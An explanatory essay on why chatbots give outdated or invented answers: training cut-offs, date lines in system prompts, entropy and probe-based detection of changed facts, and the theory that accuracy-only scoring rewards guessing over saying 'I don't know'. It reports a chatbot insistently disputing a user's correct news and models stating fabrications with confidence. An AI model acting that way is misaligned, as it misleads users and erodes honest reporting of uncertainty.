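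A model that is wrong about the date can also misinterpret gaps in its training data. Suppose a user mentions a major world event that does not appear in that data. If the event is supposed to have happened before the data ended, its absence is strong evidence that it never happened, because the training text would almost certainly contain reports of it. But reports of a later event would be missing whether or not it happened, so their absence is no evidence. A model that assumes the present is the end of its training data can therefore wrongly conclude that a recent event never happened.

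The capture of Nicolás Maduro is a natural test for a model trained on text from 2025, which would give such an event a very low probability. The Boston Globe's *Trump Venezuela updates* (2026) reports that American forces seized the Venezuelan president early on 3 January 2026 and flew him to New York. Republic World (2026) put the same questions about the capture to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok, and published the results two days after it happened. Most of the chatbots gave accurate information.

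*Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the personal blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces a long conversation in which ChatGPT disputed the news of Maduro's capture. One blogger's conversation is weak evidence of how often this happens, and so are the Gemini stories, which spread partly because they were funny. Both still show that a chatbot can defend outdated information against a user who is right.

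### Writing the date and office holders into the prompt

Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024 (Willison, 2024, *Anthropic Release Notes*). These prompts show how a developer tries to prevent both failures. In an earlier version of Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 includes the sentence "The current date is" followed by a placeholder, which software replaces with the actual date.

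Later prompts add instructions for handling old facts, which the date alone doesn't provide. The prompt of 16 April 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, gives the end of January 2026 as the model's reliable cut-off. It instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would when talking to someone from the current date. For subjects such as "the current status of elected officials", the model should give its latest information, acknowledge that this may be outdated and direct the user to web search.

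If Opus 4.7 followed these instructions in September 2026 with search switched off, it would answer the running question by saying that Starmer was prime minister as of January and that this might have changed. That answer is honest and fairly useful, though it still doesn't name Andy Burnham.

The prompt also tells the model not to agree with or deny claims about events after its cut-off when it cannot search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the same instruction with a cut-off of August 2025, so it should neither confirm nor dispute Maduro's capture without looking it up. The instruction is a sensible answer to the problem Karpathy ran into, but Anthropic's page gives no figures for how often the models comply. The Stanford results are a reason to check, since a model can repeat a date correctly without using it consistently.

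Many conversations don't use these published prompts. According to its page for current models, Anthropic publishes only one version of each core prompt, which is used in some chats with web search off. The prompts don't apply to the API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. Those companies have to supply the date themselves, and their customers can't tell from the chat window whether they have.

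Developers can also write the new fact into the prompt, as in the line about Donald Trump that Paleka and colleagues cite. Anthropic removed its clarification about the Trump presidency with Opus 4.7 because the newer training data covered it, according to daily.dev's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, which summarizes a comparison by Willison. The April 2026 prompt names no American president or British prime minister.

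Such a line depends on someone noticing the change, and some changes are much easier to notice than others. The date of an American presidential inauguration is known years ahead, and millions of people will ask about it. Burnham's arrival was known about a month ahead, and Maduro's capture came without notice. A later version of the Opus 4.7 prompt, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7*, lists Claude models released months after Opus 4.7, and Anthropic's own staff will know about those releases.

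Software can update the date in a prompt every day, but somebody has to maintain a line that names an office holder. If a developer had written "Keir Starmer is the current prime minister" into a prompt in 2025 and forgotten about it, the sentence would have become false on 20 July 2026. The model would then have had an outdated name in both its instructions and its weights, and even less evidence that the name was wrong.

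## Why outdated answers sound as certain as correct ones

Nobody can keep a system prompt up to date with every office holder, so a developer might instead use software that measures the model's confidence in each answer and searches the web or adds a warning when confidence is low. This would catch outdated names only if the model is less confident in them than in correct ones.

### Confidence as a spread of probability

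One measure of confidence is entropy, which is higher the more widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, and the sum runs over every token in the model's vocabulary. For simplicity, the following examples treat each name as a single token. A model that assigns 95 per cent probability to "Starmer" and 5 per cent to one other name has an entropy of 0.20, using natural logarithms. A model that assigns 20 per cent to each of five names has an entropy of 1.61. Low entropy means that most of the probability is on one continuation, which may be true or false.

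Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer on 20 July 2026, but the models already in use did not change. Given the same input, a model assigned "Starmer" the same probability on 19 July, when the answer was right, as on 21 July, when it was wrong. Confidence can therefore help identify outdated answers only indirectly, if models tend to assign lower probabilities to facts that later change.

### Sorting wrong names by date

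The preprint *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether anything inside a model distinguishes facts that have changed since its training. It used 1,342 facts about who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. The facts came from Wikidata, a public database that often records the exact dates someone started and left a post.

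The researchers made 3,511 questions from these, each about a particular year between 2010 and 2026. They asked six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters every question, and software checked each answer against the list of holders as it stood on 27 April 2026. The main analysis uses five categories. All the examples come from Llama-2, whose training data ended in September 2022.

| Label in the paper | What the model named | Example |
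|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | The right holder, where the answer had not changed since the cut-off | Carney as chair of the Bank of England in 2014 |
| Anachronism | An earlier holder, where the answer had not changed since the cut-off | Toshiba as owner of Dynabook in 2020 (correct: Sharp) |
| Stale-recall | Someone who had already left before the cut-off, where a new holder has arrived since | Tuchel as coach of PSG in 2026 (correct: Luis Enrique) |
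| Obsolete-current | The holder at the cut-off, whom someone has since replaced | Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 (correct: Shapiro) |
| Confabulation | Someone who never held the post | Bilić as coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026 (correct: Jelavić) |

The label "stale-recall" covers only answers that were already outdated when the training data ended. If a model with training data to June 2026 names Starmer as the current prime minister, the answer is "obsolete-current", because Starmer was still in office when the data ended. "Rishi Sunak" would count as "stale-recall", since he had left two years earlier. The paper's entropy results for outdated answers cover only answers like "Sunak", so they are indirect evidence about answers like "Starmer".

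### What an entropy alarm lets through

Mean entropy was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for these older names and 2.93 for fabrications. If the researchers used natural logarithms, these values are equivalent to choosing among about three, seven and nineteen equally likely tokens. On average, the models' confidence was lower for older names than for correct ones, and lowest for invented ones.

Outdated and correct answers overlap widely in entropy, which the averages don't show. Elbadry and colleagues set a threshold at the 80th percentile of entropy to flag only the more uncertain answers. On average across the six models, 55 per cent of the older names were not flagged. About 31 per cent of the older names had lower entropy than the median correct answer, so no threshold could flag them without also flagging at least half of the correct answers.

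| Model | Training data ended | Older names that passed the alarm | Older names more confident than the median correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | September 2022 | 60% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 40% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 37% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | June 2024 | 72% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 53% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 68% | 28% |

Some of these rows are based on few cases. Qwen gave only 18 answers of this kind in the whole dataset, so its 72 per cent could easily have been much lower or higher.

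Semantic entropy instead measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question repeatedly. The researchers generated ten answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and calculated how widely the answers were spread across the groups. They argue that the measure misses outdated names because the model keeps repeating them, as in the earlier Starmer example, but they give no figures for how often that happened.

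Models also give other kinds of wrong answers with high confidence. *HACK* (2025) examined hallucinations on questions where the model had the correct knowledge, and found that 9 to 43 per cent of these hallucinations came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and how certainty was measured. The earlier *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found the same pattern, along with many correct answers given with low certainty. A developer who raises the certainty threshold for flagging answers, in order to catch more errors, will therefore also flag more correct answers.

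### A probe for changed facts

If confidence is a poor guide, the model's internal activity might still contain a better one. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Elbadry and colleagues recorded this list at the first token of each answer and trained a linear probe on it. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

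p(changed) = σ(w · h + b)

Here, h is the list of numbers, w is the weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any total to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b, leaving the language model unchanged, until the probability is high for facts that changed after the model's cut-off and low for facts that did not. The researchers tested the probe on a fifth of the facts, which they had kept out of training.

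A fact can have changed only if the question concerns a year after the cut-off, so a probe could score well just by detecting the year in the question. Restricting both training and testing to those years corrected for this and lowered the average score from 0.96 to 0.89.

The score is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen changed fact higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. With the restriction in place, the probe scored between 0.83 and 0.95 on the six models. Methods that rely on confidence or signs of correctness, including entropy and semantic entropy, averaged between 0.49 and 0.57.

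Another probe, trained to tell older names from fabricated ones, scored between 0.89 and 0.99. Telling them apart could be useful in a product because the two errors need different fixes. Qwen's result is again the least certain.

Elbadry and colleagues explain the gap between their probe and the other methods geometrically. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of internal activity, as do those of similar probes for correctness and uncertainty. The direction for changed facts was nearly perpendicular to the other two (cosines of at most 0.136, where 0 is perpendicular). Removing the other two directions from the internal activity changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.001. The researchers conclude that any method that uses only correctness or uncertainty cannot detect outdated facts.

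The geometry is weaker evidence of independence than it seems. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle, and a probe usually still works when a few dimensions are removed. When the researchers used simple differences between group averages instead of trained probes, the direction for changed facts overlapped with the others, with absolute cosines from 0.09 to 0.60. They attribute the overlap to confounding features, which is plausible, but the finding of independence still depends on the choice of method.

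### Why near-chance detection overstates the problem

Mean entropies of 1.12 and 1.99 seem hard to reconcile with near-chance detection, because an entropy detector should beat chance if outdated names have clearly higher entropy on average. The paper does not resolve this, but its counts of answers suggest an explanation.

The AUROC figures compare changed facts with unchanged facts, whether or not the model answered correctly. Across all six models, about 17,000 answers concerned unchanged facts, and only 15 per cent of them were right. Another 73 per cent were wrong answers in a leftover category, outside the five in the table. Of the roughly 3,000 answers about changed facts, 72 per cent were fabrications. Most answers in both groups were wrong, so the groups probably have similar entropy, and entropy can't be used to tell them apart.

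This explanation is uncertain because the counts cover all years, while the scored test covers only years after each cut-off, and because the paper describes the leftover answers as training material. But if the test had excluded the leftover answers, it would have compared mostly fabrications with correct answers and anachronisms, and entropy should have done much better than chance.

The near-chance scores do not measure how well entropy indicates whether the name a user sees, such as "Starmer", is right. A more relevant figure is the 31 per cent of older names that had lower entropy than the median correct answer. If entropy carried no information, that share would have been half. Assuming that entropy follows bell curves of equal width in both groups, 31 per cent corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64. That would make entropy too weak a detector of outdated names to rely on, but the claim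 that no existing method can detect them is too strong.

The same caution applies to the paper's account of the mechanism. Elbadry and colleagues measured how much each layer's feed-forward part, which is thought to supply stored facts, added to the score of the chosen name. The pattern across layers was very similar for older names and fabrications, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.997, and they argue that this is why output confidence cannot separate the two. But mean entropy was 1.99 for older names and 2.93 for fabrications, so similar patterns across layers evidently don't guarantee equal confidence in the output.

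### Identical prompts, different cut-offs

The probe's success is hard to explain. Llama-2's training data ended in September 2022, so its weights cannot contain a report of anything that happened in 2023, yet something in its internal activity seemed to mark facts that changed that year.

The probe might be responding to the question alone, for instance because football coaches change more often than company owners. To test this, the researchers gave identical prompts to pairs of models, using facts that had changed between the two models' cut-offs. If a club replaced its coach in March 2023, for example, the change came too late for Llama-2 but in time for Mistral.

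Each model's probe then scored the prompt. Across twelve pairs of models, the probability that the model with the earlier cut-off had the higher score ranged from 0.975 to 0.998. The paper treats this as proof that the probe measures something about the model's knowledge, because both models were given the same question.

The words were the same, but the two probes were trained on different labels. The labels for Llama-2's probe placed a change in March 2023 after the cut-off, while those for Mistral's placed it before. The labels alone would produce some difference in the probes' scores.

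The comparison of Llama-2 with Qwen also seems to have included at least some facts used to train a probe, because it involved 985 prompts and the held-out fifth of the 3,511 questions is only about 700. A probe could have learned the labels for those facts and reproduced them without reading any knowledge from the model. Repeating the test on held-out facts alone would remove this doubt.

### How a model could register a change it never read about

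The probe may still be detecting something real, and there are ordinary explanations that don't require a model to know the future.

The model may have learned which kinds of facts change. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) compared changeable facts, such as who is president of a country, with permanent ones. It found consistent differences in confidence, internal representation and response to updates across all six language models evaluated. A model could learn this distinction from old text, which contains several presidents for most countries but only one birthplace for each president.

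The year in the question may also still help the probe. Even when the test includes only years after the cut-off, the year is informative because a post is more likely to have changed hands by 2026 than by 2023. Llama-2, which has the earliest cut-off and so the most later years, also had the highest probe score. The probe might do worse on questions that contain no year, such as "Who is the UK prime minister?"

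A third possibility is that the drift direction reflects competition between possible holders of a post rather than staleness as such. Elbadry and colleagues draw this conclusion from their experiments. When they added a version of the direction to a model's internal activity, the outdated name's score fell, while the current holder's score rose or barely moved. The same thing often happened with correct answers and fabrications. A post with several recent holders may produce such competition and may also be more likely to change hands again.

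Any of these signals could help a chatbot warn that prime ministers change, even if it has no information about Burnham. But a developer could get much of the benefit from a simple rule that starts a search whenever a question is about a current office holder. The published comparison has no baseline that uses only the type of office and the year, so it doesn't show how much the probe improves on such a rule.

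The signal currently seems to have little effect on the models' answers. Removing the direction changed none of the 300 Llama-2 answers tested, and fewer than a tenth of the answers from Mistral and Llama 3.1. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unknown whether larger models have the signal.

### Names the model does not recognise

Fabrication should be easier to detect, because a model's internal activity can indicate that a name is unfamiliar as soon as the model processes it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in two Gemma 2 models and repeated the main findings on Llama 3.1. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, most of which are inactive on any given text.

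The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. Then they looked for features that were active on one group and inactive on the other. One feature responded to LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", and another responded to a made-up player, Wilson Brown, and a made-up song, "Turquoise Submarine". The features that best separated known from unknown names across all four categories were in the models' middle layers.

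The researchers also tested whether the features influence the answer. On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma model decline almost every time. Blocking that feature greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature could make the model invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. They traced part of the effect to attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier words. When the unknown-name feature was strengthened, the parts of the model that look up facts about a name attended less to that name.

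These interventions were about twice the size of the model's normal internal activity in the relevant layers, so they show what the features can do more clearly than what they do in an ordinary conversation. In follow-up work, *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction that perfectly separated fake names from real ones but did not produce refusals. It made words such as "fictional" less likely and "The", a typical opening for a made-up answer, more likely. The information that a country was fake was present in the model but had little control over the output. When asked for the capital of the invented country Norlandia, the model strongly favoured repeating "Nor", the start of the country's name, at a late layer.

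A dedicated signal for fabrication may not exist either. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) searched 32,768 features and found several linked to refusals but none that marked wrong answers in general. The features most closely linked to wrong answers reflected the topic or phrasing. The paper contrasts this with an earlier account in which models decline by default but familiar names suppress that response, so a model fabricates when a name is familiar but it lacks the fact in question.

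If familiar names do suppress refusals, a chatbot is especially unlikely to withhold an outdated answer. The office of UK prime minister and Keir Starmer are both about as familiar as any subject in the training text. An unknown-name signal might stop a chatbot from inventing a career for Wilson Brown, but Starmer's name would not trigger it, and the model's link between him and the office was correct up to July 2026.

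### From internal confidence to words

Users of an ordinary chatbot can't see these probabilities or features, so they have to judge an answer by its wording. The wording can be a poor guide even when the probabilities or features could be used to detect a likely error.

Ferrando and colleagues looked for signs of uncertainty in two chat models just before they began to answer, excluding questions the models declined. In the smaller model, one feature separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on passages about unknown or undisclosed things, such as a fire whose cause is under investigation. The model often gave a wrong answer even when this feature was more active than usual.

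Asking the models directly didn't reveal their uncertainty. When the researchers asked "Are you sure you know" followed by a name, with instructions to answer yes or no, the models leaned towards "yes" even for names they had got entirely wrong. Strengthening the known-name feature pushed them slightly further towards "yes", so the answer has some connection to the internal signal. But a user who asks "Are you sure?" can't take a "yes" as confirmation.

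Models differ partly because of how their developers trained them. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested whether models recognise particular people and projects. Some often answered that they did not recognise a name, while others always produced a confident-looking biography. Kalai and colleagues argue that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, which could explain why models still invent fluent answers.

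*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that refusal features mostly reflected writing style, such as polite phrasing, official-sounding deference and apology. Only one produced the opening word that steered the model into a refusal. Training a chatbot to sound more modest could therefore change its tone without making it cautious when it should be.

### How readers judge the wording

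People tend to trust these answers more than they should. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) reports experiments in which people judged how likely a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be correct. When people saw the model's default explanations, they overestimated its accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

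An outdated answer could be particularly persuasive because the model can surround it with true details. For example, a model that names Starmer as prime minister might add that he led Labour to victory in the July 2024 general election. That detail is correct and easy to check, but it doesn't show who is prime minister in September 2026.

In the same experiments, rewriting the explanations to match the model's internal confidence brought people's confidence closer to the model's and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. This remedy is promising for fabricated answers, because a chatbot that assigned a low probability to each of three different birthdays could write that it was guessing, and the reader would know to look elsewhere.

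The same remedy could backfire when an answer was right at the end of the training data but has since become false. A model that gives "Starmer" a probability of 95 per cent would have to write that it was almost certain, which would describe its internal state accurately but mislead the user. A better warning would also account for the time since the training data ended. At the rate of change used earlier, the probability would fall from 95 per cent to about 47 per cent after 14 months, so a chatbot with no newer information should tell the user that Starmer is more likely than not to have left office.

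## Why training rewards guessing over saying "I don't know"

A model that gives three different birthdays for the same person could instead say that it doesn't know. Whether it does depends largely on how its developer trained and tested it. Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training makes some false statements statistically unavoidable, and that the usual way of scoring models gives developers little reason to train them to say "I don't know" instead. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the theory for the journal Nature and adds an experiment.

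### Generating a statement and judging one

False statements in the training text are an obvious cause of false answers, but the theory shows that a model would produce some false answers even if the text contained no errors.

The argument compares generating a statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can be used to judge statements by accepting those to which it assigns a probability above a certain threshold and rejecting the rest. A model that judges badly by this method must also generate falsehoods.

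To make this exact, let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones, with |V| and |E| the number in each. The line is at a probability of 1/|E|. Half of the test statements come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid, and the other half are random picks from E. If m is the share of test statements that the model misjudges, then err, the share of false statements among those it generates, satisfies

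err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to all statements above the line and their total probability in the training distribution.

The factor of two comes from the way the test is built. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model accepts it only if the model's probability of generating it is above 1/|E|, which is twice as large. Each false statement that the model accepts therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to m.

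The model can also wrongly reject valid statements. When δ is small, the model puts about as much probability below the line as the training distribution does. Each valid statement below the line has probability at most 1/|E|, so together they have at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the probability below the line must go to false statements.

Both corrections are small for birthdays. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is close to zero even if "I don't know" also counts as valid. Pre-training also tends to keep δ small, because it tends to rescale all the probabilities above the line by a common factor if that would improve the model's predictions.

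The theorem covers base models, which imitate their training text closely. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but this is consistent with the theorem. Such a model imitates its training text very poorly, so its δ is large and the bound is weak. The theorem also doesn't rule out removing the errors in post-training.

### Birthdays that appear once

Models learn spelling well because it follows patterns, but text about other people doesn't help them work out a stranger's birthday, which is arbitrary. For facts like this, Kalai and colleagues estimate the unavoidable errors from the singleton rate, the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the total number of training examples.

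Suppose the training data contain ten sentences that give a birthday. Four give Albert Einstein's, three give Keir Starmer's, and the last three each give the birthday of a different private person, perhaps from an obituary. Three of the ten sentences give a birthday that appears only once, so the singleton rate is 0.3.

Alan Turing devised the estimate behind this measure. If many items in a sample appear only once, many more probably don't appear at all. In the example, the estimated chance that the next birthday question is about someone missing from the data is 30 per cent. A model that guesses one of 365 dates for such a person will be wrong 364 times out of 365, so its overall error rate will be just under 30 per cent.

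A model can correctly recall singletons, the facts that appear only once in its training data. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated model that memorises every birthday in its data, including those that appear only once, and guesses only the missing ones. The number of singletons gives an estimate of how many birthdays are missing.

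Ten sentences are far too few for a guarantee. For birthdays, the full theorem says that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate and N is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 0.3 and perfect calibration, a million examples guarantee an error rate of at least 18 per cent, and a billion guarantee 29 per cent.

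Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem, because a calibrated base model produces that phrase about as often as it occurs in the text and guesses the rest of the time.

According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments largely confirm the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination. But they note that models are notorious for inventing book and article references, even though these usually appear in several places and so should have a low singleton rate. They attribute this to neural networks storing titles less reliably than databases do. That is plausible, but it means the singleton rate doesn't fully explain even fabrication.

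### Why guessing never loses

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still make these guesses after post-training because tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average if it guesses and zero if it abstains. Even a random date, with a one in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know".

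Nine of the ten influential benchmarks examined in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" gave no credit for saying "I don't know." OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the paper that a benchmark score doesn't change a model's weights by itself. Scores influence models through developers, who use them when choosing training data, methods and which version of a model to release.

The proposed repair is to charge for errors. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t), where t is a chosen confidence threshold. The expected score for answering is then

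p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining only when p is greater than t.

At t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2, which the Nature version corrects.) At 60 per cent confidence, a model's expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 90 per cent, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer.

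Some school exams are already marked this way. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, because the right threshold depends on the use. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, while a wrong figure for a lift's capacity could lead to an injury. A model given the threshold in its input can guess freely on a quiz and answer questions about lift capacity only when it is confident enough.

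### Two models with similar accuracy

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the incentive with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. According to OpenAI's published figures, the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered slightly fewer questions correctly than o4-mini but made about a third as many errors. For the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues ran the comparison again, then repeated it after telling the models to guess because only right answers would earn credit.

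| Model and condition | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini, 2025 figures | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini, 2025 figures | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini, 2026 run | 63.2% | 16.0% | 20.8% |
| o4-mini, 2026 run | 2.6% | 20.6% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, with the instruction to guess | 1.5% | 21.8% | 76.7% |
| o4-mini, with the instruction to guess | 0.4% | 20.2% | 79.3% |

A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy over all questions would put o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-thinking-mini. But in the 2025 figures, GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 46 per cent of the questions it attempted, compared with 24 per cent for o4-mini.

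When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered an additional 62 per cent or so of the question set, which added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 points of errors. Only about one in eleven of the additional answers was right, so most of its abstentions seem to have been justified.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule, because the two models come from different generations and differ in many other ways. The instruction also barely changed o4-mini, which was already guessing at almost everything.

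### What the theory leaves out

Kalai and colleagues use country capitals to show the limit of their bound. Nearly all capitals appear many times in the training data, so the singleton rate is zero and the theorem can't be used to estimate how often a model will get them wrong. The same applies to Keir Starmer's role as prime minister, which is also mentioned many times.

The theory also doesn't account for dates. It permanently classifies every statement as valid (V) or an error (E), so a model could learn V perfectly as of June 2026 and still give the wrong name in September if the answer had changed.

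The preprint comes closest to this problem in a short passage on distribution shift, the mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Its example is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which may be rare enough in the training text to mislead some models. The passage, which the Nature version omits, concerns unfamiliar questions. But "Who is the UK prime minister?" is a common question, and its wording did not change when Andy Burnham took office. The theory therefore helps explain why a chatbot might invent a name such as "Margaret Ellison", but not why it would give the outdated answer "Keir Starmer".

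The threshold rule could still help with outdated names if the model lowered its confidence over time, as suggested earlier. Starting from 95 per cent and using the same rate of change, its confidence in "Starmer" would fall below a 75 per cent threshold in a little under five months, and it should then stop giving the name alone.

### Raters and reward models that prefer confidence

When post-training relies on people's ratings, developers train a reward model to predict those ratings, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer firm wording, this process will train the chatbot to use it.

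The essay *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident answer that is slightly wrong over a hedged one that is accurate, because the confident answer seems more complete. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a similar argument and adds that rewarding long, confident answers can push a model towards detailed fabrications. Neither provides much evidence of how large the effect is.

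Measurements of reward models are more convincing. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, describes research in which reward models scored plain statements higher than statements with words stressing certainty, and gave negative scores to statements with words expressing doubt. This fits what users see, since chatbots usually state a wrong name flatly and rarely insist they are sure. The review also cites a study that found a bias towards high-certainty answers both in a reward model and in a language model trained directly on preferences.

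The effect on calibration is mixed. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning, the stage that strengthens highly rewarded outputs. But *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* also cites a finding that training on human preferences improved the calibration of confidence stated as a number, while worsening that of the model's internal probabilities. A developer who wants to flag doubtful answers might therefore do better to ask the model for a percentage than to rely on its token probabilities.

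*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of the inflated confidence that models express to a small group of internal components, which respond little to whether the answer is correct. Changing only the ten most influential components greatly improved calibration. The models had all been post-trained, so the experiment cannot show whether post-training created the bias or only strengthened it. The paper suggests that post-training contributes, citing earlier comparisons with base models.

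### Training a model to abstain

The most direct remedy is to change the reward during post-training. One option is to give a moderate reward for "I don't know". Some researchers instead train the model to state how confident it is, so that software can withhold the answer when its stated confidence is low.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on small open models. Rewarding only correct answers produced the most overconfidence. Rewards based on the Brier score, which penalises a model by the squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), gave good calibration on mathematics problems. The average penalty is smallest when the model states its actual chance of being right. For example, a model with a 60 per cent chance of being right loses 0.24 points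 on average if it states 60 per cent, and 0.40 if it states 100 per cent.

However, a model can be well calibrated on average and still be bad at deciding when to abstain. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a calibration reward reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy but did not make the model better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Before this training, the three models tested gave confidence below 50 per cent in fewer than 5 per cent of their responses. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the model sometimes produces, so it had few low values to reinforce and mostly shifted the model between a handful of high ones.

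A model that is right 70 per cent of the time could be perfectly calibrated on average by giving every answer a confidence of 70 per cent. If it had to be at least 75 per cent confident to answer, it would abstain on every question, including those it could answer easily.

Kalai and colleagues measured how much abstaining lowered the scores of four large commercial models, without retraining them. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then checked whether the two answers were consistent. If they were, the system returned the first answer; otherwise it returned "I don't know". The table gives the published accuracy and the error rates calculated from the published scores.

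| Model | Right, before and after the check | Wrong, before and after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

Every model lost some right answers but avoided roughly two to four errors for each one. Gemini 3 Pro had the least favourable ratio, losing 10 points of accuracy to avoid 19 points of errors. Even for that model, the check is worthwhile if the penalty for an error is more than about half the reward for a right answer. A leaderboard based on accuracy doesn't penalise errors, so all four models would drop in the ranking. Like other methods that repeat the question, the check would also do little about outdated names.

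Stating the penalty in the question made the models more cautious in nearly every case, but not cautious enough. When the penalty was equivalent to 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Telling a model to weigh the risk evidently can't replace training it to recognize when it is likely to be wrong.

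Kalai and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning a model on new information reduced hallucinations at first but later increased them.

### Objections and replies

Hallucination is not inevitable in language models, although several writers have argued that it is. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This system would never hallucinate, but it would be a very limited chatbot. Other theoretical work that they cite finds a trade-off between avoiding invalid output and producing a wide range of valid output, so a developer still has to decide how many useful answers to give up to avoid errors.

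According to OpenAI's summary of the work, a small model may recognise its limits more easily than a larger one, contrary to a common view that only larger models can avoid hallucinating. For example, a model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in the language, while one that has learned a little has to estimate its confidence each time.

InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) notes that there is also disagreement about definitions. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) criticise evaluation in general for concentrating on claims that are easy to verify, since fluent text can pass an accuracy check and still mislead people. Their criticism applies to this theory, though it was not aimed at it. The theory counts a response with one small error the same as a response full of errors, and it does not reward partial hedges such as "I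 would guess". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge both limits and defend their three categories as a practical improvement on two.

They also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model might learn to be careful when told that a test penalizes wrong answers, but keep guessing in ordinary conversation, where nobody mentions a penalty. Their experiment doesn't rule this out, because it used only test questions.

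The link between leaderboards and guessing is the least tested part of the argument. Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the paper with Kalai and colleagues, called the work "entirely theoretical" when presenting it. The later experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise a method that reduces errors, but it does not show that developers have rejected such methods for that reason. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it declined to answer half the questions and scored below an older model on accuracy, which is some evidence against leaderboards having a very strong effect. OpenAI, where three of the paper's four authors worked, can also change the rewards in its own training without waiting for a leaderboard to be redesigned.

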